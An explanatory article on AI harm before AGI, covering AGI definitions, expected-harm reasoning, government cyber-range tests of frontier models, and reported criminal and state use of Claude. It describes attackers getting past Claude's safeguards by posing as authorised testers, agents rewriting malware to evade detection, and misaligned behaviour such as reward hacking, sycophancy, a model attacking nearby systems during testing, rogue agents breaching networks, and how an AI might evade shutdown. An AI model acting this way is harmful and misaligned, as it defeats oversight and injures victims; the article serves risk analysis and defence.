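# Harm from AI before AGI: misuse, misaligned systems and the gap between capability and governance

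## What does "harm before AGI" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns systems at or beyond that level. "Harm before AGI" is the idea that less capable systems can also do serious damage. A person can use an AI system to hurt others deliberately, or a system can pursue aims, or use means, that neither its developer nor its user wanted. People who hold this view often add that the danger is greatest during the capability-governance gap, the period after a capability exists and before laws, institutions and defences are ready for it.

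An AI system can cause harm without being generally capable. A thief could use a system that finds flaws in a bank's software even if it is very bad at running a shop or comforting a patient.

### What people mean by AGI

There is no agreed definition of AGI, and the ones in use measure different things. Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* quotes the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which defines AGI by output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, a nonprofit that sets puzzle tests for AI, defines AGI by learning in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A system qualifies if it can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. One Useful Thing's November 2026 post *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses a narrower definition, an AI as good as most human experts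 at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. This excludes physical work and dealing with other people, and therefore most actual jobs.

People also confuse how broad a system is with how good it is. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates the two: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn by predicting the next word in a text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, roughly on the basis that breadth is enough. Other researchers require more. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need the entire internet to learn what it knows. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, complain that the term originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar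 situations, and that later writers weakened it until high test scores were enough.

So one and the same system can be AGI on one definition and not on another, and in September 2026 that is what happened.

### The dispute of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the launch its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day look back on the model as the moment when someone created AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The most striking evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle worlds in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the same software that ARC Prize wraps around every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that let it use OpenAI's own features for carrying its reasoning from one step to the next. With the second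 harness, it needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize nonetheless declined to call Astra AGI. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and the test's puzzle worlds are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) similarly argued in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of the release, that the model was a genuine advance but not proof of AGI, and that it would probably have a lot of trouble with open-ended tasks.

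Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*) and asked whether he had a financial incentive (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Huang had already announced AGI in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*), and on an earnings call he had described the milestone as senseless (TechSpot). The AGI Society, a research body, found in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that the field has no generally accepted test for AGI.

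Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and proposed to treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. By Marcus's count, Astra manages one or two. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester objects that several of the ten describe something closer to superintelligence (ability well beyond any human's) and that the critics keep changing their criteria. The objection has some merit, since a task that would defeat most experts is a poor test of human-level ability. But it doesn't help Huang, because he never set any criteria.

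People still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scoring between 97% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so the test no longer distinguishes the strongest systems. One Useful Thing judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, with odd gaps in taste and judgment. On 22 November, Elon Musk said that superintelligence was here. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to do so in about 20 hours.

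The dispute just described matters less for harm than one might expect. "Before AGI" can mean a date or a condition. If it means a date, the scope of the subject depends on who is right about AGI. The period ended in September 2026 if Huang is right, and may run for decades if LeCun is. If it means a condition, it covers any harm for which some particular ability is enough, without AGI. The relevant questions are then what a given system can do, who can get hold of it and what stands in the way, and the answers are the same whatever anyone calls the system. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* defends this second reading. A hostile expert who wants a new pathogen needs a model that is strong in biology, even if it is mediocre at everything else. The piece makes one exception, for loss of control over AI systems, which it takes to depend on AGI. That exception is disputable,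 and the behaviour of AI systems in 2026 bears directly on it.

### The working vocabulary

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Astra was clearly one in September 2026, but a model of that strength may no longer count as one a year later.

How people get access matters more for misuse. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, as they use Astra through ChatGPT, and the developer can monitor what they do and close their accounts. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and alter. A downloaded copy can run on a laptop without an internet connection, and the developer cannot take it back.

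An agent is an AI system that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. For example, an agent can book a flight instead of just answering questions about flights. One Useful Thing describes how its writer told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business. The agent screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, and designed a service for equipment salespeople. The writer stopped it when it asked for permission to start sending records requests to local governments.

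Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with harm. The most familiar is refusal, as when a chatbot declines to explain how to poison a neighbour's dog. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, computer scientist Stephen Casper lists several more for closed models: developers can leave hazardous research out of the training data, monitor a model's inputs and outputs, and watch for accounts that keep asking about dangerous biology. He thinks the full set, done well, is strong though not perfect. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train its refusals away. By Casper's count, a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing such models, finds about 15,000 versions that users have altered in this way.

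Uplift is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they had before. Suppose a hundred untrained people try to forge a convincing payslip using a search engine and ordinary software, and ten succeed. Another hundred try with an AI system as well, and thirty succeed. The uplift is twenty percentage points, or a factor of three. By this definition, a model can give a correct and alarming answer but provide no uplift, if people could already find that answer with a search. Uplift also depends on the person. A professional forger gains little except time, though time may be what matters most to someone planning ten thousand forgeries.

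### Misuse, misalignment and plain error

Malicious use means using an AI system to cause harm on purpose. A misaligned AI pursues aims or uses means that its developer and user did not want. Both differ from ordinary malfunction.

An AI agent that handles a company's payments can cause harm through malicious use, error or misalignment. If an employee tells it to pay a supplier who does not exist and pockets the money, that is malicious use. If the agent misreads a 1 as a 7 and overpays a real supplier, that is an error. If a manager tells it to finish the month with no overdue invoices and it deletes the overdue ones, that is misalignment. The agent misread nothing and competently did what its instructions literally rewarded, but nobody wanted it done. Researchers saw misalignment long before agents had access to bank accounts. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes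 a program that developers trained to collect points in a racing game, on the assumption that points would lead it to win. It learned to circle and collect points without ever finishing the race.

It matters whether harm comes from error, misalignment or malicious use, because the remedies differ. Errors such as misreading an invoice should become rarer as systems improve. We can't expect the same of misalignment, because a more capable system is also better at finding shortcuts that its instructions failed to rule out. Improvement also makes malicious use worse unless safeguards improve too.

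The definition above requires only a mismatch between what people wanted and what the system consistently and effectively did, and the racing program already meets that condition. Brookings questions the whole category on the grounds that AI models are tools that do only what humans tell them to do, and that their apparent goals are an illusion. That may be so, but the definition still applies because it doesn't require a system to have a will or an inner life.

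Real cases are not always as easy to classify as the invoice examples. Transformer cites the extreme flattery of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, which may have played a significant part in several suicides. This case is closest to misalignment, because no one intended the harm and the flattery was a steady pattern of behaviour rather than a slip like a wrong digit. A case can also combine misuse and misalignment, as when a criminal points an agent at one target and it goes on to attack three others.

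### How much harm is serious harm?

The smallest harms on the scale are single crimes, such as stealing a pensioner's savings by calling her with a clone of her grandson's voice. Such a crime can ruin a life, but the police and the courts have some idea how to deal with it.

In their study of terrorism, Casper and his co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center count an incident as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that they took these thresholds from certain frontier AI laws (statutes aimed at the developers of the most capable models), which use them to define a "critical incident" or "critical risk". For comparison, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts the toll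 at 13 dead and 5,800 seriously injured. The number of injuries was more than 100 times the threshold, though the deaths alone would not have reached it.

Under such a threshold, a cyberattack can qualify as a major incident on financial losses alone. Ten thousand separate frauds can together cost more than a billion dollars without qualifying, because the threshold applies to each event separately. Counting only major incidents therefore misses harm spread across many smaller ones.

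A catastrophe is more severe than a major incident. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as an event with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, though there is no agreed minimum number. They reserve the term "existential catastrophe" for events from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction. The case for taking harm before AGI seriously requires only that major incidents be possible with the abilities that particular systems have.

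### From forecast to record

The idea is older than the current models. In February 2018, Brundage and 25 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They considered only technology that already existed or looked plausible within about five years, so AGI played no part in their argument. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and therefore more common, to make some new attacks possible, and to make attacks in general better targeted and harder to trace. They grouped the threats as digital, physical or political.

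That study covered people with bad intentions. Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues, writing for the Center for AI Safety, widened the list to four sources of catastrophic risk. The first is malicious use, which is intentional. The second is competition between companies or states, which can push them all into releasing unsafe systems even though none of them wants the result. The third is organisational failure, which includes accidents like the one at Chernobyl and the leak or theft of a dangerous model. The fourth is that people may lose control of AI systems. Malicious use and loss of control are the two routes to harm described at the start of this section, while competition and organisational failure mostly explain why defences might not be ready in time. They acknowledged that AI systems in 2023 were not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk they described.

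As late as July 2025, Brookings held that AI companies were not very close to building anything capable of threatening humanity, and that misalignment in narrow systems could have dire consequences, but only within particular domains. The second point may well be right, but it is less reassuring if one of those domains is computer security.

In 2026 the debate about harm from AI shifted from forecasts to actual events. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by October the Harvard Gazette was reporting that rogue agents from four leading AI companies had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia. Even hundreds of breaches do not necessarily amount to a major incident in the sense above. There is also more evidence about hacking than about biological and chemical terrorism, where Casper said that there had been no major incidents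 so far and that there is less open research to judge by. He expects the risk of a major AI-enabled attack to become credible within months or a year or two, if it isn't already, but this is still a forecast.

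## Why might serious harm not need a general AI?

The case for expecting serious harm before AGI rests on four premises:

1. To carry out a harmful task, one needs only the abilities which that task requires.
2. AI abilities grow unevenly, so a system can be excellent at one thing and poor at most others.
3. Today's systems are already strong in some of the abilities that harmful tasks require.
4. Some people want to carry out those tasks and can get hold of the systems.

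If all four are true, someone could do serious harm with an AI system that is far from general. Transformer compares such a system to a toddler with a gun. It predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest.

This argument is incomplete, because a strong ability doesn't always give uplift. A man who wants to blow up a bridge but can't get explosives gains nothing from a system that reads maps very well. Anyone making the argument has to show that AI provides the missing ability, not just that it can do impressive and dangerous-sounding things. Most of the serious disagreement about harm before AGI is over whether AI provides that ability.

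None of the premises assumes that AI systems are sentient, meaning able to feel or experience anything. When a person misuses an AI system, the person supplies the motive. When a misaligned agent deletes a company's unpaid invoices, the company loses the same money whether or not the agent felt anything. Sentience may matter a great deal for how people ought to treat AI systems, but it doesn't change the damage those systems can do.

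### How much harm to expect

The four premises establish at most that serious harm is possible. To estimate how much harm to expect, multiply four quantities:

expected harm = people with intent × share able to act × chance of success × damage per success

Insurers reason in much the same way. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow a standard insurance model in which the total loss up to time t is the sum of the losses from each event:

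X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If the size of a loss doesn't depend on how many events there are, the average total loss is the average number of events times the average loss per event. The first three factors in the product above give the average number of events, and the last gives the average loss per event.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people a year would like to shut down a factory by breaking into its computers. One in a thousand has the skill, so ten people try. One attempt in five succeeds, and each shutdown costs $50 million. That makes two shutdowns a year and an expected harm of $100 million. Then someone releases an AI system that is good at hacking and little else, and one person in a hundred can try. The expected harm rises to $1 billion, even though the share of people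 able to act has risen by less than one percentage point.

Suppose that stopping the factory also takes knowledge of its machinery, which only the original ten people have. The AI system helps ninety more people break in, but they don't know how to stop the factory once inside. Only ten people could stop it, as before, so the expected harm is still $100 million.

| Invented case | People with intent | Share able to act | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm per year |
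|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 0.1% | 20% | $50 million | $100 million |
| AI supplies the only missing skill | 10,000 | 1% | 20% | $50 million | $1 billion |
| AI supplies hacking skill, but few people know the machinery | 10,000 | 0.1% | 20% | $50 million | $100 million |

The bottleneck cancels the whole increase only while it lasts. If a later system can also explain the machinery, expected harm rises tenfold at once, even if AI has become no better at hacking. So a few years without serious harm are weak evidence of safety when a single obstacle is holding attackers back.

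The $1 billion in the example is spread over twenty shutdowns, so none of them counts as a major incident.

The product is a simplification because it treats the factors as independent. The ninety newcomers would probably fail more often than the ten experts. If they succeeded once in fifty attempts instead of once in five, they would add about two shutdowns a year rather than eighteen. The factors are also hard to estimate. Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with new medicines. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and only need to find out how often a drug causes it, whereas nobody has a full list of what could go wrong with frontier AI. They propose that some teams write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely and how costly each one is.

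Even without good numbers, the product helps show which factors AI changes. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. That leaves the number of people with intent roughly unchanged and raises the other factors. AI also lets each attacker try more often, which the simple product leaves out. This fits the NCSC's description of recent AI-assisted attacks, reported in IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, in which the attackers used familiar weaknesses and gained speed, persistence and low cost.

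### A drug-discovery program that proposed poisons

Software that does a single job offers the easiest test of whether a harmful task requires only the abilities specific to that task. Fabio Urbina and three co-authors published such a case in 2022. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) recounts that the organisers of a Swiss arms control conference had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. The company had a program that proposes new molecules and penalises toxicity. To prepare the talk, its researchers changed the program to reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had proposed 40,000 highly toxic molecules, including a nerve agent and others that appeared to be even worse, though the researchers made none of them.

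This program couldn't have planned a crime or even held a conversation. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that Urbina and his colleagues showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, but that nobody has tested whether the new molecules are as toxic as predicted. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objects that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI inventing more.

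That objection is a good one. A would-be poisoner who can't make any of the known agents is no better off with thousands of new candidates, because the hard part is making the substance. Urbina and his co-authors warned, however, that many companies synthesise chemicals to order and that few checks would stop them from making a new and extremely toxic one. If they are right, making the substance is easier than it looks. But then much of the danger comes from poor regulation of chemical suppliers, and only part of it comes from better AI programs.

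### Uneven ability in hacking tests

There is more evidence about hacking, because researchers can let a model attack an imitation company network, called a cyber range. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built one named "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from first looking around the network to taking full control of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours, while AISI's underlying study, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gives 14 hours for an expert.

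The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps of the attack on average. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 9.8 with the same budget of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Raising the budget tenfold, which takes money but no particular skill, improved results by up to 59%. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. By May, a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

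AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models of February 2026 completed fewer than 1.5 steps on average. Mythos Preview also failed, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so it was never really tested on the industrial part. The newer version then completed all seven steps in 3 of 10 attempts. Capabilities in biology are uneven in a different way. AISI finds that frontier models have far surpassed PhD-level experts at answering biology questions, but considers this knowledge far from enough to match the help a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory.

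So ability is uneven, but the weak spots don't necessarily last. Unlike the molecule program, the models are also general-purpose systems, and they got better at hacking while getting better at much else. The argument still holds, because it requires only that some dangerous ability arrives before the rest. By Marcus's count, for example, GPT-6 Astra fails most of his tests of generality, but it is one of the two strongest models at hacking that AISI has reported on.

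AISI also estimates the longest hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measuring each task by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth each year. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

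These estimates are rough, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test has little room left to measure further improvement. Still, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and other researchers get similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimates 5.7 months for hacking since 2024. AISI calculates 4.2 months for software work in general, using data from METR, a research nonprofit. The growth is almost certainly fast, though its exact rate is uncertain and it may not continue.

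### The model that OpenAI rated "Critical"

OpenAI grades its models for dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model is graded Critical for hacking if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also receives this grade if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this grade for the model Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI gave Astra the grade in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time a model had received it.

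Part of OpenAI's evidence came from ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, on which Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and while taking it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

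OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests and did the grading. A company has a reason to describe its product as powerful, although this grade also brought OpenAI delays and restrictions. The published examples concern a browser and an operating system, and it is a matter of judgment whether these amount to "many" critical systems. There is better outside evidence on whether the model meets the condition of developing new attacks from a general goal.

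That evidence comes from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models had an objective but no instructions for reaching it, so they had to form hypotheses about the network, test them, and build or repair their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

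AISI switched off the safeguards for these runs. Ordinary users can't do that, so fewer people could use the model for an attack. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and in OpenAI's own tests the model refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with an attack. Open-weight models offer no lasting protection of this kind. AISI found that they trailed the frontier at hacking by six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and that the gap is now smaller.

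### Power and water systems

A model that is good at breaking into office networks isn't necessarily good at attacking the systems that run a power grid or a waterworks. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports on a test of this by the cybersecurity company Frenos. Frenos gave ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to put together the steps of an attack, with 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded only 18% to 32% of the time. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded 36% of the time, and the best American open-weight model 5%.

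These results suggest that one can't infer a model's skill at this task from its general standing. But Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check the figures, and a security company benefits when its potential customers are worried. More importantly, the models only wrote attack plans. They might do better with more elaborate software around them, as Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas thinks, but these results don't show that they could carry out an attack.

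The machinery in the factory example also has a real counterpart in industrial plants. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes the main remaining obstacle as knowing how to cause physical damage, which takes years of work in an industry to learn. AI may be starting to weaken this obstacle: an intruder at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, was looking for data to steal until Claude identified the utility's industrial gateway as a valuable target. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered ransomware attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. Ransomware locks up computers until the victim pays, so criminals can use it without knowing how the industrial equipment works.

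### Two objections to the tests

AISI acknowledges that its ranges lack live defenders. The Last Ones had no security team or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy had software that monitored each machine for malicious activity, but no human defenders. AISI had also turned off a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that should have been harder to get to. Fifteen hours is also a long time to go unnoticed in a monitored network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the NCSC, therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

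These points are correct, but they mainly lower the chance of success against well-defended targets, and attackers can choose their targets. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) he wrote that AI progress changes the risk for every organisation. Some defences also fail to notice AI agents. When AISI let agents probe a copy of its own live systems, one basic commercial alerting product flagged nothing they did, though AISI also has more advanced monitoring. Some features of the test also held the models back. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets or a human guide could improve them.

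The objection is not decisive, because the targets where an attack does the most damage are not always the best defended. A large bank may well be both valuable and hard to break into, but water systems seem less well protected. Sabin reports that many operators of critical services are short of staff and money, and that even testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt a service people depend on.

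A different objection is that completing a task in a test is not the same as doing damage in the world. In Zero Energy, the models' goal was to obtain a scrambled form of an administrator's password, which does no harm by itself. AISI's tests provide some evidence about the chance that one part of an attack succeeds, but almost none about the damage that would follow. A real attacker would also have to get into the network, get round the model's safeguards and outpace any defenders.

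How well an AI's test scores indicate a risk of serious harm depends on the crime. Someone who wants to steal files or demand a ransom has done most of the work once they control the network. A saboteur who controls a chemical plant's network still has the hardest part ahead, and a poisoner with a list of toxic molecules has barely begun. Test scores alone are therefore weak evidence of a risk of physical catastrophe. They are much stronger evidence of a risk of extortion or theft, which can also be expensive enough to count as serious harm.

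### Does loss of control require AGI?

Transformer doesn't explain its view that loss of control requires AGI, but there is a good argument for it. A person who misuses an AI system makes up for whatever the system lacks. If it can't open a bank account, the fraudster opens one himself. A system that acts against everyone's wishes has no one to do this for it. To stay out of human control for years, it would have to hide from people who are looking for it, find computers to run on, pay for them somehow and recover from surprises, and failing at any one of these could end the attempt. On this reasoning, the exception follows from the premise that one needs the abilities a task requires, because staying free of human control requires a great many.

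Whether this is convincing depends on what "loss of control" means. If it means permanent loss of human control, the reasoning is plausible, though not conclusive. Hacking may be an unusually versatile skill, since a system that can break into computers could use them to run copies of itself, and might steal money too. If it means only that nobody stops an agent before it does serious damage, a few hours may be enough, and the agent may need to be good at little besides hacking. OpenAI already takes this second possibility seriously. *Path to Astra* treats misaligned actions by the model, alongside malicious users, as a route to severe harm, both during development and after release.

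It would be strong evidence against Transformer's claim if a system that clearly fails tests of generality kept running for weeks after its developer tried to shut it down. The claim would look stronger if agents that escape their restrictions always got stuck at the first unfamiliar obstacle, or if people could stop them within hours of noticing. The number of incidents matters less than how long the agents last once somebody is trying to stop them. Researchers can also test the component skills separately, such as copying a model to a new machine, obtaining computing power and hiding from monitoring.

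Such tests measure what a system can do, not how inclined it is to do it. OpenAI tempted two models to attack nearby systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while the more capable Astra never did. The more capable model was therefore less inclined to overstep, at least in this setting. The July break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents is evidence that control can fail for long enough to do damage, but it doesn't show whether a system short of AGI could stay out of control for good.

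## What have criminals and state hackers done with AI so far?

To learn what real attackers achieve with AI, we need records of actual attacks, because tests on imitation networks don't show this. AI developers have published many such records since 2025, and police and security agencies have recently added their own. The records suggest that attackers' use of AI changed fairly quickly. In mid-2025, criminals mostly used AI systems as assistants that wrote code and text. A year later, AI agents were carrying out most steps of some attacks, while people picked the targets and collected the money.

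### The reports of 2025

Anthropic publishes reports on the misuse of Claude that it detects. *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (The Day After AI, 2025) summarises the report from 27 August 2025, which covered extortion, employment fraud, ransomware development and the targeting of critical infrastructure. The people responsible included ordinary criminals, North Korean operatives and a group with links to China. They used Claude to write code, analyse data and draft text for their operations.

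This kind of help is valuable to extortionists who copy a company's files. They usually threaten to publish the files, so they have to work out which ones the company would pay to keep private. Reading through stolen data is slow, dull work that a language model does well. One case study in Anthropic (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to go through data that malware had collected and build profiles of the victims.

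The model did far more in the next case, which Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. According to Knutsson's *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*, the attackers built software that let Claude inspect systems, find weaknesses, collect passwords and sort the stolen data. They got past Claude's safeguards by passing the work off as authorised security testing. People stepped in only a handful of times, mainly to approve major decisions. A small number of the attempts succeeded.

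Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Knutsson and a law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* (2025), give the same figure, but both took it from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm it. The figure also depends on how work is measured, since approving a break-in takes a minute but may matter more than a thousand automated requests.

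Claude also made mistakes. Knutsson reports that it mistook public information for secrets and sometimes invented passwords. A spy has to check such results, which uses up some of the time the AI saved.

Anthropic compared 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% used AI to make attack tools such as malware. Anthropic rated 33% of the users as medium or high risk in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. Most of the growth came from people using AI for the steps after a break-in, such as moving from one computer to the next. These figures cover only the people Anthropic caught, so the share could have risen because its investigators got better at spotting serious attackers, even if attackers had not changed.

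### Spies, extortionists and a lone activist

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases of hacking, fraud, surveillance, propaganda and weapons development from December 2025 to August 2026.

The spies who used AI most thoroughly were a group with at least one Russian-speaking member. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The spies targeted more than 20 organisations, concentrated in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. They copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority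 in North Africa. They also tampered with hotel guest Wi-Fi to reach the phones and laptops of people they were interested in. Russia's embassy in Washington gave no immediate reply when asked for comment, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (CNA, 2026).

The group used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People mostly stepped in to improve the automated workflows. Defenders should worry most about how the group handled malware. When a security company learns to recognise a malicious program, the attackers normally have to build a new one, which takes time and money. The group's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its programs and, if so, rewrote them until they went undetected. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get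 round new detections faster than defenders produce them. Anthropic is right to be cautious, because rewriting a program doesn't hide what it does once it is running.

The extortion cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment for not leaking it. One French-speaking member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for access keys that developers had left inside by mistake. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then copied login tokens for more than 40 companies within about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. One victim, a technology provider, lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, the attackers reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They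 also claimed, without independent confirmation, that they could control the charging of electric cars at the homes of an energy company's customers.

Smaller operators targeted a surprising number of organisations. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The activist stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a search engine that let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates in Hunan, though one had already interned at a security company.

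A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to access a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach the model failed.

In all of these hacking cases, people still chose the targets, decided how to profit from them and reviewed the results. Anthropic adds that in several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. So the share of work done by AI doesn't measure harm. Automation lets one attacker handle many victims at once, but the harm to each depends on what the attacker finds and does with it.

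### What Anthropic can and can't see

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's account of its own product. The company has some reason to play misuse down, because it is embarrassing, and some reason to play it up, because spies' interest in a model makes the model look capable. Anthropic also reports that it banned the accounts in every case, which reflects well on the company.

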